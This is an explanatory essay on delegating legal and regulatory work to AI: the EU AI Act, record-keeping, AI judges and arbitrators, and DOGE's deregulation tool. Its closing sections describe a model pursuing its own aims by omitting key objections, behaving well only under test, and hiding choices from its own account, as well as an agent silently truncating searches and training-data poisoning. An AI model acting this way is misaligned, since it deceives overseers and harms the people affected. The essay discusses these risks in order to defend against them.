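The high-risk uses listed in the EU's AI Act include AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law, or apply the law to particular facts. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in event logs and make human oversight possible. Courts that use the systems also have duties. The Act's preamble adds that humans must still make the final decisions.

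A law firm that reviews its client's documents isn't a judicial authority, so this entry doesn't cover it. The list doesn't mention sorting responses to a consultation either. The same model could therefore be high-risk when a judge uses it but largely unregulated by these provisions when a law firm does.

Some tools for judges are also exempt from the Act's high-risk rules. The preamble excludes purely administrative work, such as anonymising judgments. A system on the high-risk list can also be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a "preparatory task" for an assessment. The Act's examples of such tasks are indexing, searching and translating files. The provider must document why it thinks the exemption applies, and a system that profiles people never qualifies.

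Summaries are hard to classify. Software that puts a case file in date order looks preparatory. An assistant like the one in the Los Angeles trial, which recommended whether each legal requirement was met, applies the law to facts and would almost certainly be high-risk. A ten-page summary of the evidence falls between the two. Its provider could call it preparation, but if the judge reads the summary instead of the file, an omission could decide the case. It is safer to treat such a tool as high-risk unless the judge will read the evidence anyway.

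These duties don't apply yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July had already postponed the high-risk rules, according to *When the agent becomes a witness* (Robinson, 2026). The rules for the listed uses, including those in courts, will now apply from 2 December 2027. The delay also covers the requirements to log automatically and to keep logs for at least six months.

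### Records worth keeping

A team that wants to defend its work later shouldn't wait for the EU's logging rules. The cases above suggest keeping at least the following:

- the written standard or list of themes, and every version of the prompt, with dates and the reasons for changes;
- the name and version of the model, its settings, and the extracted text that the software sent to it;
- a list of everything that went in, and of whatever search terms or other filters removed beforehand;
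- the output for each document or response, including borderline results and processing failures;
- how the team drew its test samples, the labels that people gave before seeing the software's answers, and any later changes;
- who checked the results, what they corrected and who approved them.

For each significant point, officials should add a note recording which responses raised it, who considered it and what they decided. An expert should keep the failed prompts as well as the final one, at least until the courts agree on what counts as methodology.

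In a memo on 3 December 2026, the US Attorney General told prosecutors to consider whether a company can reliably account for what its AI did and what people instructed it to do, according to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026). The memo creates no new legal duty and prescribes no method of record-keeping, but it mentions "zero data retention", an arrangement in which a model's provider doesn't store prompts and outputs.

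This is difficult for companies because courts often want the provider to keep nothing. Duane Morris' *Protecting AI Work Product Without Blocking Expert Discovery* (2026) describes *Air-Evac v. Aetna*, a Connecticut case in which the parties agreed in November 2026 that enterprise AI tools could process protected material only if they didn't train on it or retain it. A team can satisfy both demands by having the provider delete its copy and saving its own log on a system that the court's confidentiality order allows. The log will contain pieces of the other side's documents, so the team has to protect it and eventually destroy it like the originals.

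Some lawyers will be tempted to keep fewer records, since an opponent can't obtain a record that doesn't exist. The *Air-Evac* order is a better solution because it lets both sides keep full records without handing them over automatically. It treats prompts, outputs and logs as protected work product, but experts must still make their required disclosures, and the court can still order more for good cause.

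A record of the review should include the software's outputs as well as the prompt, because vendors change and retire models, and an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt on different days. If a judge asks two years later why the software rejected an email, rerunning the prompt may produce a different label, and only the saved output will show what the software did at the time.

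## How much more could be handed over

In the LinkedIn case, software already makes the final decision on whether a document is responsive. Lawyers, judges and officials disagree about how much further this should go. Some would limit software to work like that in the LinkedIn case, where people can estimate the error rate by checking a sample, while others would let it decide whole cases. Courts, arbitrators and American agencies have begun to experiment, and their results give some evidence about who is right.

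### Only work that a sample can check

The most cautious view allows any amount of delegation, as long as someone can measure the error rate on a random sample. Jeremy Pickens takes nearly this view of discovery, arguing that sampling and validation matter more than the technology. Green applies a similar standard to government by demanding that agencies produce evidence before they rely on human oversight.

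Lawyers can test a tool without trusting the vendor or understanding the model. A lawyer who labels 1,000 random documents without seeing the tool's answers can then compare the two and learn roughly how often the tool is wrong, whether it is a classifier from 2012 or an LLM from 2026. If researchers build a good answer key for chronologies, lawyers can start delegating those too.

The alternative to unvalidated software is usually a person whose work hasn't been validated either, since law firms rarely measure how much a junior's summaries leave out. Sometimes the person does worse than the software. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes a 43-page appendix that Justice Stephen Breyer attached to a 2010 dissent, listing federal officials whom the president could remove only for cause. A Stanford research tool called STARA, which uses an LLM to survey statutes,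 repeated the task in under an hour. It found 93% of the officials on Breyer's list and at least eight more who plausibly belonged there. One of the eight was the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose protection from removal the Supreme Court struck down about a decade later.

Nobody has a complete answer key for this task, so nobody can calculate STARA's true recall. A judge who refused to use it for that reason would have had a worse list. A clerk couldn't easily tell what STARA had missed, but could look up every provision it had found.

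### Interpretation, if a person verifies it

Others think this kind of checking is enough to let an LLM interpret texts and help write opinions. Judge Kevin Newsom, of a federal appeals court, made the best-known proposal in a 2024 opinion, which suggests that courts consider using LLMs to work out the ordinary meaning of words. The case was about whether an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Newsom consulted an LLM and found its answer helpful, though it didn't determine the outcome. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Suggests Courts Should Consider Using "AI-Powered Large Language Models"* reprints part of the opinion, which calls the idea a "modest proposal".

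*AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines a more ambitious arrangement, in which an LLM contributes to the judicial opinion while the judge keeps control of the reasoning and responsibility for the result. This is a modest departure from current practice, since many judges already work from drafts by their clerks. A judge can often check a draft against the file much faster than write one, so the parties would get their decision sooner.

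Judges have started to use AI, but not very often. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the federal judges who replied to a survey had used an AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. They and their staff mostly use it for legal research. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that judges also use it for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings. Ho and Martin report that about a fifth of respondents ban AI from their chambers.

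Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* notes that only 112 of 500 judges replied, including six from appeals courts. If judges who are curious about AI were more likely to answer, the survey overstates the share of judges who use it. The survey measured how many judges use AI, so it is not evidence that their decisions got better or worse.

Relying on verification has a serious weakness, because there may be nothing to check an interpretation against. A clerk can look up a cited case, but a judge has nowhere to look up whether a trampoline is landscaping. Ho and Martin mention one experiment in which LLMs predicted the consensus meaning of disputed words about as well as judges did, and other research in which the answers changed a great deal with the wording of the prompt. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl,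 Henderson and colleagues, 2025) objects that private interests shape the models. The company that builds a model chooses how to train it, and a judge can't see most of those choices.

The person checking a draft may also have caused its errors. Ho and Martin put a made-up holding into a question about a real case, and the model's answer built on it as if it were real. A judge who misreads a precedent could likewise get back a draft that argues for the misreading. So checking works fairly well for a draft's quotations and citations, but much less well for its conclusion.

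### Decisions by software

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that courts should be willing to let software decide cases outright if it does the job well enough. Volokh, a law professor, thinks that what matters is the quality of the opinions, however the software produces them. He proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. It might go like this:

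1. The software and ten average judges write opinions in the same ten cases.
2. A panel of experts reads the opinions without knowing who or what wrote them.
3. The software passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do.

The software doesn't have to be better than the best judges, because courts can't fill every post with them. Volokh would first have the software write drafts for a judge to review. If judges almost never had to change the drafts, he would "promote" the software to decision-maker, much as a law firm stops checking every brief by an associate who becomes a partner. He accepts that this would generally require changing the constitution.

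He expects decisions to be fairer as well as faster, because software has no friendships with lawyers and doesn't run for re-election. Testers can also give it the same case twice, changing only the defendant's race, which they can't reliably do with a human judge. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, argues that textualists, who think judges should apply the words of the law as written, must welcome AI judges to be consistent.

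Parts of Volokh's contest have since taken place in some form. Ho and Martin cite a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to their peers' in about 75% of comparisons. The professors rated 3.5% of the AI answers harmful, compared with nearly 40% of one colleague's. But the questions were common hypotheticals, which are much tidier than a real dispute with conflicting evidence.

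In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that earlier researchers had run on 31 federal judges. The participants decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, and the researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which followed precedent, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model act more like a judge, but none worked.

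In a later experiment, human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. The judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models made none, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of a 2026 lecture by Posner.

Posner isn't sure that this counts in the models' favour. He pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and few people would want them as judges. If a rule leaves room for discretion, two judges who reach different results may both be right. Still, a defendant who makes a poor impression has good reason to prefer a decision-maker that ignores it.

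LLMs are sometimes swayed by factors other than the law and the facts. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) used LLMs to simulate jurors in controversial criminal cases and found that their early impressions persisted and that ideology and affinity affected their decisions. The researchers had given the models diverse juror profiles, so some of these effects may have come from the models playing their assigned roles. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that a person's prestige swayed models less than it sways people, but that models had a stronger tendency to see victims as virtuous. The results also varied between models and between runs. A model that applies one legal rule perfectly may therefore be less reliable in a case that depends on somebody's character.

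Even with better models, Volokh's contest of ten cases would be too small to reliably reveal rare but serious errors. Software that got something badly wrong in 5% of cases would have a 60% chance of avoiding such an error in all ten (0.95¹⁰). A bigger contest would help with that, but it would still measure average quality, which doesn't show the effect of one model repeating the same mistake across cases. When one judge in ten misreads a statute, the other nine may read it correctly, and an appeals court can notice the disagreement. A single model deciding every case would make its misreading the normal practice, and its consistency would make the mistake harder to see.

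A court also couldn't save money by replacing the expert panel with other models. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLMs graded legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. They ranked the compared methods in the same order, but each model's scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### An AI arbitrator

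Volokh suggested testing AI judges in arbitration first, because both sides can consent to it. The American Arbitration Association announced a partial version of this in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), a service for construction disputes that have two parties and need no witnesses. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes how it works. The software summarises the claims and evidence, and the parties check and comment on the summary. A human arbitrator reviews both and confirms how the software should structure its analysis. The software then drafts an award, which the arbitrator can revise before making it final.

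In Volokh's terms, the software is still an assistant. The association estimates that it cuts costs by 35% to 45% and time by 20% to 25%, but these figures come from early testing. By March 2026 the service had issued no awards, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Once a dispute has started, a party that benefits from delay has little reason to agree. Without any awards to examine, there is no evidence yet on whether they would be fair.

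Letting the parties correct the summary is probably the best part of the design. They know what happened on the building site, so they can spot omissions that an arbitrator would miss. It is less clear how carefully the arbitrator will check the rest, and Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* reports that the association has published no firm guidance on this. This matters because a Canadian decision has set aside a different award for relying too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance in an award with no obvious mistakes, such as invented cases.

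The association trained the software on more than 1,500 past awards. Omer Er, a lawyer interviewed for *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, warns that this could preserve old biases and suppress arguments that don't appear in those awards. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) advises parties to write with "AI readability in mind", using clear headings and a logical order of exhibits. This is sensible advice for human readers too, but if headings and exhibit order affect the software's draft, the party with the tidier file gains an advantage unrelated to the merits of its case.

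### Decisions only by people

Some scholars would want humans to keep judging cases even if software were more accurate. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it could accurately predict a good human judge's decisions, because it would predict them from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Pasquale, in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, criticises people who treat law as an algorithm that applies set rules to facts to produce outputs.

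If a court orders a family out of its home, someone accountable for the decision owes the family the court's actual reasons. An LLM can write plausible reasons, but Posner doubts that those reasons produced its answer. He would also leave close cases, where the law could support either side, to people: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, in an article on AI adjudication reviewed on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, warn that data-driven adjudication might limit how judges gradually change the law as they decide new cases. They also warn that citizens might lose interest in public institutions if machines settled their disputes.

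Volokh replies that human judges often can't explain why they believed one witness over another, and often issue one-line decisions. His argument is strongest in routine cases, such as the Los Angeles default judgments, which attorneys had only a few minutes each to check, so the debtors got a human decision with little reasoning behind it. Requiring a person to decide, however accurate the software is, means accepting some wrong judgments that software would have avoided, often against people who can't afford a lawyer.

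The case for human decisions is therefore much stronger in a hard custody dispute than in lawsuits over unpaid credit card bills. In the debt cases, a court could let software decide and give the losing side the right to a fresh decision by a person. But a debtor who never answered the lawsuit probably won't ask for one.

### Choosing rules to repeal

American agencies have tried AI on decisions that affect far more people than one lawsuit does. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) links this to the Trump administration's wish to rescind many regulations while cutting the staff who would do the work. According to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, the administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) planned to run about 200,000 federal regulations through an AI tool and delete about half of them. The housing department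 used the tool on 1,083 sections of its rules in under two weeks, and one employee said it made several errors.

The instructions for a DOGE tool pitched to the housing department are now public. *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) shows that the software first judged whether a statute required each section and recommended what to delete. Staff could then agree, disagree or exclude the section from the process. According to the slides, staff were "in full control of which regulations stay", but the instructions made deletion "the default case". Staff had to write three or four sentences to justify keeping a section against the software's advice, but only one to justify deleting a section against its advice.

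A reviewer who disagreed with 500 proposed deletions would therefore have to write at least 1,500 sentences, while agreeing with them all only required selecting "agree". An elected government is entitled to prefer fewer rules, and people chose this default, not the software, but it makes that political preference look like the result of legal analysis. Several of the nine criteria were also matters of policy, such as whether a rule's costs to private parties appeared to outweigh its public benefits.

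FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that it is unclear whether HUD rescinded any rule on the tool's advice. DOGE's slides claimed a time saving of 93%. According to FedScoop, they estimated that people would take about 36 hours to review more than 100,000 public comments, or about 1.3 seconds per comment. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that review often took weeks. OMB's *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192* reports that agencies issued 646 deregulatory actions that fiscal year, but it doesn't attribute them to AI, and one action may cover many sections.

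The Transportation Department has planned to go further and have Google's Gemini draft new rules. Its general counsel told colleagues, "We want good enough", according to meeting notes quoted by ProPublica. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) reports that officials believed AI could do 80% to 90% of the drafting. At a demonstration in December 2025, Gemini produced a draft within minutes, but AutoConnectedCar's *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026) reports that its output often lacked legally required content. These projects have shown that AI can write rules quickly, but not that the rules are sound.

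### Five questions before a handover

A court or agency doesn't have to choose one of the four views for all its work. It could ask the same five questions about each task:

| | Labelling documents for discovery | Deciding a building dispute on paper | Choosing rules to repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone check the output? | Yes, with a blind sample | Partly, because experts may disagree about the result | Partly, because some criteria are policy judgments |
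| Can someone reverse an error? | Often, but not after the other side has read a privileged letter | Rarely, since courts seldom overturn awards | Yes, though the harm may come first |
| Do errors repeat across cases? | Yes, within a case that uses one prompt | Yes, if one model drafts every award | Yes, if one prompt covers every rule |
| Can the affected person contest it? | Not easily, because the other side can't see what is missing | Yes, at least when checking the summary | Yes, through comments and lawsuits |
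| Could someone gain by manipulating the input? | Yes, though most documents predate the lawsuit | Yes, since both parties write for the software | Yes, by writing the prompt or flooding the comments |

A task can be handed over without good answers to all five questions. If errors are easy to reverse and the affected person will notice them, an agency can tolerate weaker checks. A task whose results nobody can check or reverse is a bad candidate, even if the software did well in tests.

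An advantage of repeated errors is that a tester who finds one can often fix the rest by changing the prompt. Until a tester finds it, though, the error affects everyone in the same position.

Accuracy tests use honest input, so they don't show how easily the software can be manipulated. Someone who learns that a certain phrase wins cases will use it in every case. Volokh regards hacking and the exploitation of glitches as the main practical danger of AI judges. Attackers can also target the training data. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges* cited research suggesting that spending as little as $60 on expired web domains could be enough to plant a false fact in a model's output.

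### When cheap errors cost too much

Suppose an agency has 10,000 consultation responses to sort. People would cost £100,000 and make 400 errors. Software would cost £1,000 and make 600 errors. The software saves £99,000 and makes 200 more errors, so the two options break even when each extra error costs

(£100,000 − £1,000) / (600 − 400) = £495

Delegation pays if an error costs less than that. For example, at £200 per error:

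| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | £100,000 | £1,000 |
| Errors | £80,000 | £120,000 |
| Total | £180,000 | £121,000 |

The software is £59,000 better only if an error costs the same whichever response it affects. Suppose that 500 of the responses are handwritten letters, mostly from older people without internet access, and that the software misreads 300 of them, where people would have misread about 20. When errors are scattered at random, officials still learn about most problems from other responses. When errors are concentrated in these letters, officials might never learn that a proposed online-only service would shut the writers out. If the policy then costs the 500 letter-writers more than £118 each, their losses exceed the £59,000 advantage.

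The agency could have people sort the letters and leave everything else to the software. At £10 per response, the letters would cost £5,000. People would make about 20 errors on them, and the software would make its other 300 errors on the rest:

£6,000 + 320 × £200 = £70,000

This costs less than either option and produces fewer errors than people would make alone. But the agency has to know where the software makes errors, which means sampling the letters separately, because an ordinary sample of 200 responses would contain only about ten letters.

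An irreversible error is harder to deal with. Suppose one response warns that a bridge design could collapse, and missing that warning would do £10 million of harm. If the software misses a warning that people would have caught, the harm cancels the savings from about 170 such consultations. Delegation stops being worthwhile if it raises the chance of such a miss by 0.59 percentage points per consultation. That is one extra miss in about 1.7 million responses, far too rare for a test on 10,000 responses to detect. The agency would do better to identify the responses that could contain such a warning and have an expert read all of them.

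### Whoever selects the facts

A person who makes every decision can still have very little influence over it. Suppose ten facts bear on a case, five on each side, and each fact doubles the odds in favour of its side. A judge who knows all ten should think the two sides equally likely to be right. If the software leaves out three of the facts that favour the defendant, the odds in the claimant's favour become

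2⁵ / 2² = 8 to 1

The judge can be impartial, read every word of the summary and still get the case wrong.

This can happen without bad intentions. Ho and Martin asked an AI agent whether a federal agency had properly answered the objections to its repeal of environmental regulations. In 18 minutes the agent searched 88,800 comments, read more than 500,000 words and wrote a useful memo with citations. Ho and Martin saw only when they inspected its steps that it had taken just the top ten results of each search, apparently to save money. A judge who read only the memo would have had no reason to suspect that an important objection might be missing.

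SweetREX would have given software a similar influence over new rules. According to its slides, it would sort the arguments in hundreds of thousands of comments into groups, and staff would select the arguments that belonged in the final rule. If the software left out an argument, staff would have to find it some other way before they could select it.

An official who writes the prompt, or a company that trains the model, can also use this influence deliberately to favour a policy without touching the final decision. The model might also acquire aims of its own in training, without anyone intending it. There seems to be no published case of a model slanting a lawsuit or consultation for this reason, but a case would be hard to recognise. The model could leave out a few strong objections in the cases that mattered to its aims, without inventing anything, and do excellent work on all the others.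 Each omission would then look like an ordinary mistake.

Random audits offer limited protection against this. If a model slanted five summaries out of 1,000, an auditor who checked 50 at random would have a 77% chance of missing all five. Auditors should check a larger share of the cases in which somebody, or the model, has most to gain. A model that can recognise a test could also behave well only during tests. Ho and Martin warn courts about vendors using the example of Uber, which identified police regulators and showed them a version of its app with phantom cars that never arrived. The warning applies equally to models, so test files should look exactly like ordinary work.

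A second model from another developer can make its own selection from the same documents, and a person can check where the two selections differ. This helps less if both models tend to miss the same things, or if an official who wants a certain answer writes both prompts. It is safer to give the opposing party, or the people who responded to the consultation, access to the full record where confidentiality allows, because they have their own reasons to look for what is missing. Ordinary code outside the model's control should also record every search and every document the model opened. Ho and Martin found the ten-result limit by inspecting the agent's steps, and a model could deliberately leave such choices out of its own account.
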